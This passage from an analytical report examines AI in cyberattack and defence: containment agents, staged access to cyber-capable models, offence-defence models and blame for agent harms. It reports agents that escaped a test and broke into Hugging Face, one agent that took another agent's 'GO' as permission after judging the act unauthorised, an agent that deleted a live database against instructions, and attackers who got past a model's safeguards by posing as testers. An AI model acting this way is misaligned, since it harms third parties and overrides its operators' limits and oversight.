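| Reversibility | Reconnect it in a minute | Delayed treatment can't be undone |

The laptop is a good candidate for automation, but the records are not. Segmentation also helps, because an organisation can cut off one part of a divided network and keep the rest running. Without segmentation, it may have to choose between doing nothing and disconnecting everything.

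A containment agent is also a risk itself. It needs permission to disable accounts and isolate machines across the network, which is hard to reconcile with the principle of least privilege. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC and its partner agencies in four other countries also warn that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review them. An attacker who took over such an agent, or learned what triggers it, could use it to shut the organisation down. Limiting how many machines the agent may isolate in an hour would reduce that danger but slow the response to a large attack.

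Organisations seem ready to take more of this risk. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-assisted detection is easy to trust. AI-led containment isn’t* (2026) cites a survey in which 91 percent of security practitioners planned to give AI more autonomy in 2027. The article is sponsored, so the figure deserves some suspicion, and "more autonomy" could mean anything from sorting alerts to disconnecting servers.

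The British government plans to build a Cyber Shield that would use AI agents to find and repair weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. The reason, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, is that the NCSC expects attackers to move at machine speed and leave fewer chances to detect them. Computer Weekly reports that "red" agents would look for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend against them, and that they might not need a person to intervene.

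Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* lists the system's requirements, including AI that can explain its actions and is reliable enough for live networks. The agents would share information across the country, but each organisation would control its own. This makes sense given the hospital example, because a national agency can't know which of a hospital's servers are safe to disconnect at a given moment.

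Chismon, who works for the agency building Cyber Shield, says that nobody yet knows how to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough to use. The NCSC plans to publish a research agenda on the problem. In September, Chismon told organisations that they shouldn't wait for AI to protect them and should keep improving their security in the traditional way.

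## Does giving defenders the strongest models first buy them time?

Defenders can't yet rely on AI to remove intruders, so repairing flaws before an attack matters even more. In 2026, AI developers gave selected defenders early access to their strongest cyber abilities so they could find and repair flaws while attackers still had weaker models. AISI calls this interval "preparation time", and it ends when attackers get a model of similar strength that they can use without restrictions.

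### Who got access

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public. According to Nolan (2026), the company feared that the model would make large-scale AI attacks more likely that year. It instead gave access through Project Glasswing to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised the participants free use of its models worth as much as $100 million, and said it would donate $4 million to groups that work on open-source security. In June it invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

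Anthropic chose the members mainly for the importance of their software. According to its system card, it used software to monitor these users for misuse but didn't block their requests. That makes sense, because a defender looking for a zero-day makes the same requests as an attacker. The developer Simon Willison, who had no part in the project, thought it necessary to restrict access (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*).

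OpenAI made GPT-5.5 generally available in late April, with filters that block many security requests, and relaxed the filters for people it had vetted. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), published on 7 May, describes three levels of access.

| Version | Who can use it | Intended security work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Anyone | None in particular |
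| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Defenders whom OpenAI has vetted | Reviewing code, analysing malware, checking patches |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A few defenders of critical infrastructure, after stricter checks | Penetration tests with the owner's permission |

In OpenAI's example, the ordinary version of GPT-5.5 refused to write a demonstration exploit for a publicly known flaw. The version for vetted defenders wrote one, but only GPT-5.5-Cyber would try it on a live system. Since 1 June, individuals using the most permissive models have had to log in with a phishing-resistant method. Vetted defenders still can't use GPT-5.5 to steal passwords, deploy malware or attack other people's systems.

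OpenAI designed GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse fewer cyber requests than GPT-5.5, not to be much more capable. It went further with Astra. On 1 September it announced a broad release but at first limited the model's most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

The US government has limited releases too. In May, The Decoder reported that the White House was considering regulation of such models. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more closely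 than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Delaying a release helps defenders only if they can use the model to repair flaws while the public waits.

### Is the head start long enough?

Suppose open-weight models catch up after *L* months, and defenders need *F* months to find a flaw, *R* to repair it and *I* to install the patch. The time they have to spare is

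*M* = *L* − (*F* + *R* + *I*).

AISI's comparison of open and closed models put *L* at 4 to 7 months. If defenders need one and a half months to find the flaw, two to repair it and one and a half to install the patch, the work takes five months and *M* ranges from a one-month shortfall to two months to spare. The repair time matches the two months that maintainers and companies spent on the PHP flaw in section 6, and the installation time is close to Verizon's median of 43 days, but the search time is a guess. With the lag of 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for most of 2025, defenders would have had one to five months to spare.

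The result depends on who has to install the patch. The table keeps the same search and repair times and uses the owners from section 1.

| Owner | Time to install | Total work | *M* if the lag is 4 months | *M* if the lag is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 1 day | 3.5 months | 0.5 months | 3.5 months |
| Typical owner | 1.5 months | 5 months | −1 month | 2 months |
| Hospital | 3 months | 6.5 months | −2.5 months | 0.5 months |
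| Small firm | Never | Never finished | None | None |

A head start for defenders can reduce exposure even if it ends before the typical owner has fixed the flaw. If attackers got the new ability on the same day as defenders and found the flaw at once, the typical owner would be exposed for five months. A four-month head start would cut that to one month.

But the formula understates the risk to owners who install patches slowly, because it ignores that attackers can use the tools they already have to work out the flaw from a published patch. In this example, the patch comes out after three and a half months, and the typical owner installs it six weeks later. Owners are at risk during those six weeks however far behind the open models are. Early access can only cover finding and repairing the flaw, which defenders can finish with between half a month and three and a half months to spare.

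Three and a half months is realistic for a company like Mozilla, but it looks too optimistic for the volunteers in section 6, whose backlog of unpatched flaws was still growing in November.

*L* is also uncertain. AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made, so the lag could be longer. It could also be shorter in practice, because AISI counts only open models. GPT-5.5 became generally available about two weeks after Glasswing began, and The Decoder put its more permissive version roughly level with Mythos in attack tests. From then on, the head start depended on OpenAI's filters as well as Anthropic's limits on who could use Mythos, because one careful developer can't preserve a head start if a competitor releases a similar model without good safeguards.

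On 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)). By then, attackers were already starting to use ARTEX. Most of the autumn attacks exploited old weaknesses, so the victims mainly needed to fix known flaws, and a model that finds new ones would have prevented few of the attacks.

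### Small organisations and false defenders

Most of Glasswing's launch partners are among the world's largest companies. Dental practices and town councils can't join, even though cheap agents have made them worth attacking.

Giving large suppliers access first also helps small organisations that use common software, provided they install updates. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, a dental practice gets the patch without having to use Mythos Preview itself. But if the practice uses a booking system written just for it, no supplier will check that system for flaws. Individuals can apply to OpenAI for access, but a firm with no security staff has nobody to apply or to act on the findings.

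Admitting more organisations also makes it more likely that an intruder will gain access to the model. Suppose each member has a 1 percent chance of letting an intruder use its access during the head start, and these chances are independent. With 50 members, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39 percent. With 200 members, it is 87 percent. The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos* mentions an investigation into reported unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through an outside vendor.

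An attacker may also lie to get access. The GTG-1002 group posed as legitimate security testers, but it only had to convince a model, and an identity check should be harder to pass. An attacker who steals a real defender's account avoids the check, so OpenAI's login rule matters as much as its vetting.

Still, vetting doesn't have to be perfect to give defenders time. If an intruder uses a vetted user's account, the developer can monitor the activity and cut off access, which the maker of an open-weight model can't do. So even with a few compromised accounts, most attackers would still have to wait. This protects less well against a spy agency, which may need only one account and a few days undetected. It also depends on somebody acting on the monitoring, especially under Glasswing, where the software didn't block anything.

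### Refused during an investigation

Safeguards can also block defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, it wanted AI to analyse their commands and attack code. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reports that Hugging Face tried commercial American models, which refused. Hugging Face said the models' safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

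The team switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face wrote that "the attacker was bound by no usage policy," while the defenders were bound by one.

Vetted access is supposed to solve this problem. OpenAI had been offering it for malware analysis since at least May, so a team that had already joined might have had fewer refusals. But a company that has just found an intruder can't wait for an application to go through. Developers could reduce the problem by keeping staff on call who can approve an urgent request within minutes, or by vetting response teams before an attack, which is also when the containment decisions in section 7 have to be made.

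Defenders would need open models even if vetting were perfect. Evidence from a break-in often contains passwords and customers' data, and AISI lists private hosting, with nothing sent back to the developer, among the benefits of open weights. GLM-5.2 was the strongest open model at attack tasks that AISI had tested by July. Its release brought attackers closer to the frontier, but it also gave Hugging Face a model it could use. Any policy that tries to lengthen the head start by discouraging open models would also make it harder for defenders to get such models.

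### Keeping code-breaking research secret

AI developers face a similar choice about what their models discover. In July, Anthropic published its attack on the HAWK signature scheme and another on a weakened version of AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's data. Neither attack affected any system in use. On 30 November, Anthropic published theoretical work on lattices, the mathematics behind some of the new encryption standards, after showing it to outside cryptographers and the US government.

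On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but that the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

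Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They wrote that the new post-quantum standards are unaffected. The companies have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models and withheld their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

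The head-start formula gives a much worse result here, because replacing encryption takes years. In June, President Trump gave federal agencies until 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, and until 2035 to finish the whole migration. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems by mid-2027. AISI's lag may not apply to mathematics, but a head start of a few months would not be enough. The NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later, and no later upgrade can protect those copies. Secrecy is therefore more useful here than for a browser flaw.

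Accounts differ on whether the government also tried to stop the research. VandeHei reports that the administration asked the companies to pause, partly because officials feared that China could steal the work, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. Reuters reported that the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive work and limits on commercial users, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. The NSA has since disputed reports that it asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

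The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues against slowing the research (Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). Goldwasser supports careful disclosure, with time to prepare repairs when a discovery threatens systems in use. But cryptographers trust a method only after many people have tried and failed to break it, so less research would give them less reason to trust it. Nobody can assume that a discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and Anthropic and OpenAI, who cite the article, want to continue their research, but these interests don't weaken the argument.

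The risk of theft is the best reason for a pause, since rivals can't steal work that nobody has done. But if rivals are close to finding the weaknesses themselves, a pause protects nobody and leaves defenders unaware of them. Restricting access to the results removes much of the theft risk and lets the search continue, so Goldwasser seems to have the better case. The timing also favours research. In July, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green as thinking there could be no better time for AI to become good at code-breaking, because the world is already replacing its old methods and can still test the new ones.

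Secrecy also causes problems. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reports that the lack of detail about the research led to rumours that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, worries that frightened organisations will rush their upgrades and cause outages. He wants independent cryptographers to be briefed and free to speak.

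Partial secrecy may not last. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred which kind of encryption might be affected from the methods the NSA told operators to remove in its guidance. Nobody has confirmed his guess, and the guidance doesn't describe those methods as broken. But hostile governments now know there is something to find, and they can read the same guidance.

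### Should testing tools be public?

Developers of agentic penetration-testing frameworks also have to decide whom to trust with them. ARTEX's author released it to everyone at the same time, including the attackers described in section 3.

There are good reasons to publish such tools. A free tool may be the only penetration test a small firm can afford, and the firm can use it without persuading an AI company that it deserves access. Security companies can study the code and learn to recognise the tool's traffic before they encounter it in a break-in. Capable attackers can write their own software, as GTG-1002 did almost a year before ARTEX appeared, so keeping every tool private could leave honest testers with worse tools than spies have.

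However, a framework supplies the orchestration that many attackers can't build themselves. Releasing one also gives defenders no head start. Criminals can use the tool the day they download it, while defenders get a list of problems that may take months to fix. The author also can't take the tool back after releasing it, as ARTEX's author found in October.

According to Microsoft, prominent Chinese state-backed groups adopted the free framework ARTEX, so even highly skilled attackers evidently found it worth using. That weakens the argument that attackers will build their own tools anyway. A free framework may matter more to a gang without programmers.

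Goldwasser's case for open research is harder to apply to these tools. Publishing the attack on HAWK led its designers to withdraw the scheme, but publishing ARTEX still left each owner to run it, understand the results and fix the problems. The owners most at risk were the least likely to do so.

A delay seems better than either extreme. An author could give a new framework to established testers and security companies a few months early so they can write detection rules, then publish the code and the rules together. A lone programmer can't check identities as OpenAI does, or switch off a leaked copy, so some attackers would get it early. But most would have to wait until publication, when many of their targets could already detect it.

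## Does AI favour attackers or defenders in the long run?

Giving defenders a head start makes most sense if AI will eventually make software hard to break into, because defenders then only have to get through the dangerous period before that happens. If AI gives attackers a lasting advantage, a head start only delays the damage. Researchers disagree about which outcome to expect, partly because they define "advantage" differently.

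Lohn (2025), a researcher at Georgetown University, collected nine arguments that attackers have the upper hand and nine that defenders do in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*. Lohn then considered how AI would affect each argument, at levels of ability from the assistants of early 2025 to systems far beyond human experts. The effects pointed in different directions, and Lohn concluded that no single verdict applies to the whole field. The answer also depends on whether you measure spending or break-ins, since defenders might spend more every year and still suffer fewer break-ins. Section 1's measure, the amount an attacker must spend for an even chance of getting in, avoids some of this confusion.

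### One success and many barriers

The best-known argument that AI favours attackers is that they need only one success. Lohn imagines a superior defending agent that finds a million likely ways in and closes them all, and an inferior attacking agent that finds a thousand. If even one of the thousand isn't among the million, the attacker has a way in. But this assumes the two agents search more or less at random. If the better agent finds everything the weaker one finds, the attacker has no way in. The argument therefore depends on how much their discoveries overlap.

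Defenders can reply that an intruder usually has to get past several barriers (section 1). AI speeds up both intruders and the people trying to catch them, so its effect here depends on which side gains more speed. Lohn points out that defenders partly control the pace. They can make a system pause for a person's approval before it encrypts a disk or sends out a large file, which would hinder a fast agent more than a patient spy.

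Defenders also build the systems that attackers have to work in. Most organisations do this badly because they can't afford experts. Lohn thinks that if expert-level AI became cheap, every organisation could set up its systems as well as the best-defended companies do now, and a small firm might become a harder target than a large one because it has less to protect. This is probably the best argument that AI favours defence in the long run, because defenders can leave out connections that an attacker would need, and this works even if they don't stay ahead of attackers.

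However, defenders have to keep their systems running. Lohn expects AI to help a great deal if it makes owners more confident that a patch won't break anything, and suspects that defenders have more to gain from speed than attackers, who are already fast. Dave Chismon of the NCSC is less hopeful, because much defensive work is slow for reasons other than a shortage of skill. In matches that Balassone and colleagues ran between AI agents, the defenders' lead disappeared once their repairs had to keep services available, which supports Chismon's caution.

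### Why half the repairs achieve so little

A simple model shows how much repair defenders need. A program has *N* flaws that somebody could find, and defenders have fixed *F* of them. An attacker finds *a* flaws at random, without knowing which ones still work. The attacker fails only if all *a* are among the fixed ones. If C(*F*, *a*) is the number of ways to choose *a* flaws from the fixed ones, and C(*N*, *a*) the number of ways to choose them from the whole list, the chance that the attacker holds at least one working flaw is

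1 − C(*F*, *a*) / C(*N*, *a*).

The table uses a program with 100 flaws and an attacker who finds 10.

| Flaws fixed | Chance that the attacker has a working flaw | Average number of working flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.9% | 5 |
| 80 | 90% | 2 |
| 90 | 67% | 1 |
| 95 | 42% | 0.5 |
| 99 | 10% | 0.1 |

If half of the 100 flaws are fixed, the attacker fails only if all ten flaws it finds are among the fixed ones, which is about as likely as ten coin flips all landing heads. If 95 are fixed, an attacker who finds ten flaws will miss all five that still work more often than not. Fixing the last five lowers the attacker's chance of success by 42 percentage points, compared with about a tenth of a point for the first 50 repairs.

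Partial repair helps defenders more if the attacker has to get past two barriers. Suppose that takes any two working flaws. With 95 flaws fixed, the attacker's chance of success is then 8 percent, compared with 42 percent when one working flaw is enough.

Better tools for the attacker have the opposite effect. An attacker who can find 50 flaws instead of 10 has a 97 percent chance of success against the program with 95 flaws fixed. Defenders who stop after fixing 95 percent of flaws because that was once enough could lose nearly everything they had gained.

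### When both sides get better tools

The averages in the last column follow a formula from Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, who asked what happens when both sides invest more. If the attacker can find *A* flaws and the defender *D*, and neither number exceeds *N*, the attacker can expect to hold

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

zero-days. Suppose the two sides are always equally good at searching. In a program with 100 flaws, the attacker has 9 zero-days on average when each side finds 10 flaws, 25 when each finds 50, 9 again when each finds 90, and about 1 when each finds 99. Growth on both sides therefore helps the attacker until each can find half the flaws, and helps the defender after that.

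Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern OD-scaling, for offensive-then-defensive. When both sides have found few vulnerabilities, they have mostly found different ones, so the attacker can exploit those the defender has missed. Later, the defender has found so many that few such gaps remain. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a border wall, which is nearly useless when half built because an army can go round it, as Germany went round France's Maginot Line in 1940. Doubling the wall's budget can therefore more than double the protection. In their model, a better search tool has the same effect as a bigger budget, so they expected automation to help attackers first and perhaps defenders later.

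But this ending is hopeful only if what matters is how many zero-days the attacker holds. An attacker who needs only one is hardly worse off at the end. When each side has found 99 of the 100 flaws, the attacker has no zero-day only if both missed the same flaw, which has a 1 percent chance of happening. The attacker's chance of holding a zero-day is at least 99 percent at every stage, from one flaw each to 99 each. If the two sides really searched independently, equal progress would hardly protect anyone against such an attacker until defenders had found every flaw.

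### Same tools, new code, missing patches

Attackers and defenders increasingly use similar models, so their searches may not be independent. Suppose that eight of the attacker's ten discoveries are flaws that any good tool finds, so defenders have already fixed them, and the other two are random. The attacker's chance of finding an unfixed flaw falls from 99.9 percent to 79 percent with 50 flaws fixed, and from 42 percent to 11 percent with 95 fixed. If the overlap is complete and the defenders' tool is at least as good, the attacker finds no unfixed flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe also concluded that more overlap favours defence.

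Older evidence suggested that attackers and defenders seldom find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite Eric Rescorla's 2005 argument that attackers were unlikely to rediscover a flaw that a defender had found. They judged that the best later research supported him but did not settle the matter. The duplicate reports in Anthropic's ledger (section 6) suggest that AI has made overlap more common, although they show overlap among defenders, not between defenders and criminals. Overlap also helps attackers until maintainers repair the flaw, because it raises the chance that a criminal has found it too.

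The model also treats the list of flaws as fixed, but programmers keep adding to it. If new code brings *k* flaws a month and defenders repair a share *s* of everything present each month, the number left open settles at

*k* × (1 − *s*) / *s*.

If ten new flaws appear each month, the number left open settles at 90 if defenders repair a tenth of all open flaws each month, 10 if they repair half, and about one if they repair nine-tenths. AI may raise both the number of new flaws and the share repaired. Lohn expects it to produce more code and services to protect, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (October 2025 update) warned that AI coding assistants can introduce vulnerabilities. If AI tripled the new flaws from 10 to 30 a month and raised the share repaired from 50 to 75 percent, 10 would remain open, the same number as before.

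Finding flaws faster is not enough to raise that share, as the backlog example in section 1 showed. In the model from *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026), overloaded staff also become worse at deciding which flaws matter, so a surge in discoveries can lead them to repair the wrong ones.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* finds that the expected number of exploits stays finite only if attackers' activity grows more slowly than defenders discover flaws and more slowly than they patch them. As a rough illustration, suppose defenders repair half the open flaws each month while the number of attackers on each remaining flaw grows by 50 percent. Total activity then shrinks by a quarter every month, because 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. If the number of attackers per flaw instead multiplies by 2.5 each month, total activity rises by a quarter every month, and a few neglected flaws account for most of it. No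 real population of attackers grows forever, but the result is a good reason to look for the oldest open flaws as well as improve the average repair time.

Missing patches matter most, because *F* depends on which patches each owner has installed. Suppose the maker has fixed 99 of the 100 flaws. An owner who installs every patch faces a 10 percent risk from the attacker who finds ten flaws. An owner who installs 95 faces a 42 percent risk, and one who installs 59 faces a 99.6 percent risk, hardly better than if the maker had fixed nothing. These figures understate the risk to slow owners, because attackers can also learn from the published patches instead of searching at random.

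### Can automated attackers deceive?

A count of flaws does not cover what happens after an intruder gets in. In *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, Maschmeyer (2026) argues that attackers depend on deception, because they must enter and manipulate a system unnoticed, while defenders depend on detection. Language models are good at finding patterns in large amounts of data but poor at original trickery. Automation therefore makes attackers more efficient, but not much better at reaching a difficult goal undetected. Maschmeyer, who teaches cybersecurity policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology, calls this difference between the two sides the "Automation Gap". He expects it to widen as the stakes rise, because the best hackers rely most on cunning and the largest organisations have the most data for detection software.

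Maschmeyer finds support in the GTG-1002 campaign, which failed against most of its roughly 30 targets and relied on well-known tools that a good security team could detect. Another example is a group of activists who used Claude and ChatGPT to steal 150 gigabytes of data from the Mexican government. They needed more than 1,000 prompts. A month earlier, a group called Chronus had taken more than 15 times as much data without AI.

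These comparisons are weaker than they look. We don't know how many of the 30 organisations a human team would have got into, so the failures don't show that automation made the campaign worse. The amount of data stolen also depends on how much the system held. The Chronus case shows that people can do great damage without AI, but it doesn't show that AI adds little.

Later evidence fits the claim about deception fairly well. Irregular found GPT-6 Astra barely better at hiding than its predecessor, and Zorz observed that the autumn frameworks were noisy. But noise matters little to an extortion gang that finishes before anybody responds, so Maschmeyer's argument is strongest for spies who need months of hidden access.

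The claim about originality has held up poorly. Maschmeyer wrote that people still seemed better than AI at finding the most prized flaws, such as zero-days in the iPhone's operating system. The article appeared on 8 April 2026, the day after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By September, Astra had built a working attack on the official release of a browser without ideas from people (section 5).

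Maschmeyer's forecast also depends on three conditions: both sides keep adopting AI, organisations patch faster, and AI developers don't switch to a fundamentally different kind of model. If patching stays slow, Maschmeyer accepts that attackers may win even though the technology suits defenders better. The patching condition is sensible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because supporters can blame almost any bad year for defenders on slow patching.

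### The cost of looking everywhere

*Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that AI had helped defenders on balance until then, but gives three reasons this might change. One is the cost of computing. Older security tools were cheap to run, so defenders could use them everywhere. If the best results require a lot of computing, a company that pays $10,000 to search one program thoroughly needs $5 million to search 500, while an attacker can spend $10,000 on whichever program looks weakest.

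AISI's tests support the premise, since bigger budgets let models complete much longer tasks. But the example leaves out that defenders can share the cost. If 10,000 organisations use the same program, they can split the cost of one search for a dollar each, or the program's maker can pay for all of it. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel cost $1.2 million, which is very little for software that runs on most of the world's servers. Searches of programs that only one organisation uses are harder to pay for, though the nine British government organisations in section 7 spent only about £32 per finding on their own code. So far, finding enough people to check the findings has been a bigger problem for defenders than paying for the searches.

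Another reason is full automation, which CNAS treats mainly as a wartime problem. Sophisticated cyberattacks have needed months of preparation, which has made them hard to time with an invasion. Lohn likewise thinks faster attacks could become useful in a conflict that lasts only days, though the autumn attacks didn't test this.

The last reason is that AI makes mistakes, and mistakes harm defenders more than attackers, as Chismon also argued in section 7. The evidence for this is good, since the agents on the Cairn server could fail for 16 hours at one university and still break into others.

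### The forecasts and the autumn attacks

| Source | Expectation | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel and Dafoe | Better search tools help attackers first and may help defenders later | Discoveries rose sharply, but most reported open-source flaws were still unpatched |
| Lohn | Mixed effects, with no overall winner | Mixed effects, though this forecast would be hard to disprove |
| CNAS | AI may help attackers more | Attackers tolerated failure well, but computing costs were not defenders' main problem |
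| Maschmeyer | More crime against weak targets, and less intense conflict between states | Attackers mostly used old weaknesses, but state-backed groups adopted the tools too |
| National Academies | Attackers gain in the near term, and defenders could gain later | The near-term forecast looks right, and it is too early to judge the other |

A few months of evidence, whether quiet or full of attacks, are a poor guide to whether AI will favour attackers or defenders in the long run. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the United States and Britain, warned that AI could transform attack and defence within months. On 22 September, Martin reported that software makers had since issued patches at record rates, while nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Defenders seemed to be ahead at that point, but five weeks later a response firm turned away as many victims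 in one day as it had in the first half of the year.

By section 1's measure, the balance moved toward offence for organisations with old, unrepaired weaknesses, because free frameworks and cheap models let an attacker spend less for the same chance of success. It is much less clear that it moved for organisations that had kept up with repairs. CISA found that the frameworks mostly exploited familiar problems, and the NCSC's *Cyber chief*, a news release, blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. These are failures to use existing defences, and they don't show that good defences had stopped working.

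For the same reason, the attacks do little to settle the dispute. CNAS, Maschmeyer and the National Academies could all have expected weak targets to suffer, so the harm to those targets supports all three views. Attacks by skilled groups on well-defended organisations would be more informative. Microsoft reports that prominent Chinese state-backed groups adopted ARTEX. This counts against Maschmeyer's view that automation probably makes the most advanced attackers less effective, because these groups had other methods and chose this one. The evidence isn't decisive, because they may have used the frameworks only for easy work and done the rest by hand. The espionage also doesn't show that conflict between states has become more intense.

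### Who can finish the repairs?

The best evidence about well-funded defenders is Mosk's (2026) *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, a study of the large American firms that received Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, compared them mainly with Chinese technology firms, which couldn't get the model. Relative to those firms, the firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points from 1.4 percent, mainly because fewer were already under attack at disclosure.

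Mosk concludes that defenders found and fixed more flaws before attackers could exploit them. That is plausible, but the number of exploited flaws didn't change. Suppose firms disclose 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them, or 1.4 percent. If the firms then disclose 2,800 and attackers again exploit 14, the share falls to 0.5 percent, although attackers have as many flaws they can use as before. The study is good evidence that the extra disclosures didn't help attackers, which was a reasonable fear, but weaker evidence that they hurt attackers.

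The unchanged number has at least two possible explanations. Attackers may have been improving too, so that the firms would have suffered more exploitation without Mythos Preview. Or the firms may still have so many flaws left that even doubling discoveries makes little difference, as in the top rows of the flaw-counting table. Mosk's figures can't distinguish between them. Mosk also acknowledges limits to the comparison: Anthropic chose the firms, Chinese firms follow different disclosure rules, and the data don't show whether users installed the fixes.

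Success at these firms may also shift the danger to other companies. Independent researchers, who earn money by reporting flaws, didn't have access to Mythos Preview. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code, which the model hadn't searched yet. Criminals have the same incentive to move, but they won't tell those companies about the flaws they find.

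In the long run, the well-funded firms have a plausible way to win. The National Academies describe a "continuous" defence, in which AI constantly checks settings, repairs flaws and looks for intruders. It uses a single up-to-date picture of all the organisation's systems, which outsiders lack. The plan also includes formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, so defenders don't have to find them one by one. Lohn notes that even superhuman attackers would have fewer ways in if more systems were provably secure. But a proof covers only what is in the specification, and it won't stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen password.

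The forecasts differ most on poorer organisations. Maschmeyer expects them to bear the brunt of AI-powered attacks because they can't afford advanced defences, while Lohn thinks cheap expertise could help them more than anyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national control of AI, sides with Maschmeyer, warning that organisations and states already behind may fall further behind. It draws on the idea that the balance depends on the cost of building and managing a capable organisation as well as on technology. For example, a clinic with a free AI model still has to decide when it can do without its server during a restart.

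The disagreement is largely about whether AI defence can work without a security team. Today it can work for common software that a supplier repairs, but not for a booking system written for one dental practice (section 8), because the practice has nobody to check an agent's findings and make the repairs. So for the next few years, a small organisation's safety will probably depend more on how much of its software somebody else maintains than on its own AI.

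Moving the practice's bookings to a well-run online service would help, but it would also put many practices' records in one place. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters broke into a single software provider and took data from about 200 of its customers. If small organisations all rely on a few suppliers, most may be safer in an ordinary year, but many more will suffer at once when a supplier fails.

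## Why does it matter whether the harm was intended?

When an AI agent copies the records of 200 dental practices, the patients lose their privacy whether a gang sent the agent or a laboratory lost control of a test. But the practices' best response depends partly on which of these happened. Hugging Face had to make such decisions in July 2026 without knowing who was behind its intrusion, because OpenAI said whose agents were involved only a week after Hugging Face had cut them off.

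### Wants, instructions and actions

Asking whether a break-in was intended mixes up what the operator wanted, what they told the agent to do, and what the agent did. These can be very different. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that a man in Australia wanted a place in a fitness class that was already full. He asked his agent to get him one, and it allegedly broke into the booking software and took another customer's place.

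| Case | What the operator wanted | What the operator told the agent | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian gym user | A place in the class | Get me in | Allegedly hacked the booking system |
| OpenAI's July test | To measure attack skill | Solve these tasks | Broke into Hugging Face |
| Jason Lemkin at SaaStr | A working application | Change nothing without permission | Deleted the live database |
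| GTG-1002 | To spy on about 30 organisations | You are working for security testers | Broke into a handful of them |

The last row shows why instructions are poor evidence of intent. A victim usually has even less evidence, because its logs record only what the agent did.

An agent's written reasoning is another kind of evidence. OpenAI found that one of its agents had recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised, and had paused. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. Such a record helps a developer decide what to retrain, but it is not evidence of what anyone at OpenAI wanted.

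### Four degrees of blame

Criminal liability generally requires a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind, as Just Security explains, and society mostly reserves punishment for people who acted deliberately. The lines between states of mind vary from country to country, but a company testing an attacking agent could cause the same break-in in four ways:

- **Intent.** The company tells the agent to break into a competitor's network.
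- **Recklessness.** An engineer warns that the agent can reach the internet, and the manager runs the test anyway. The manager knows about a serious risk and takes it without a good reason.
- **Negligence.** Nobody checks the connection, although a reasonably careful company would have.
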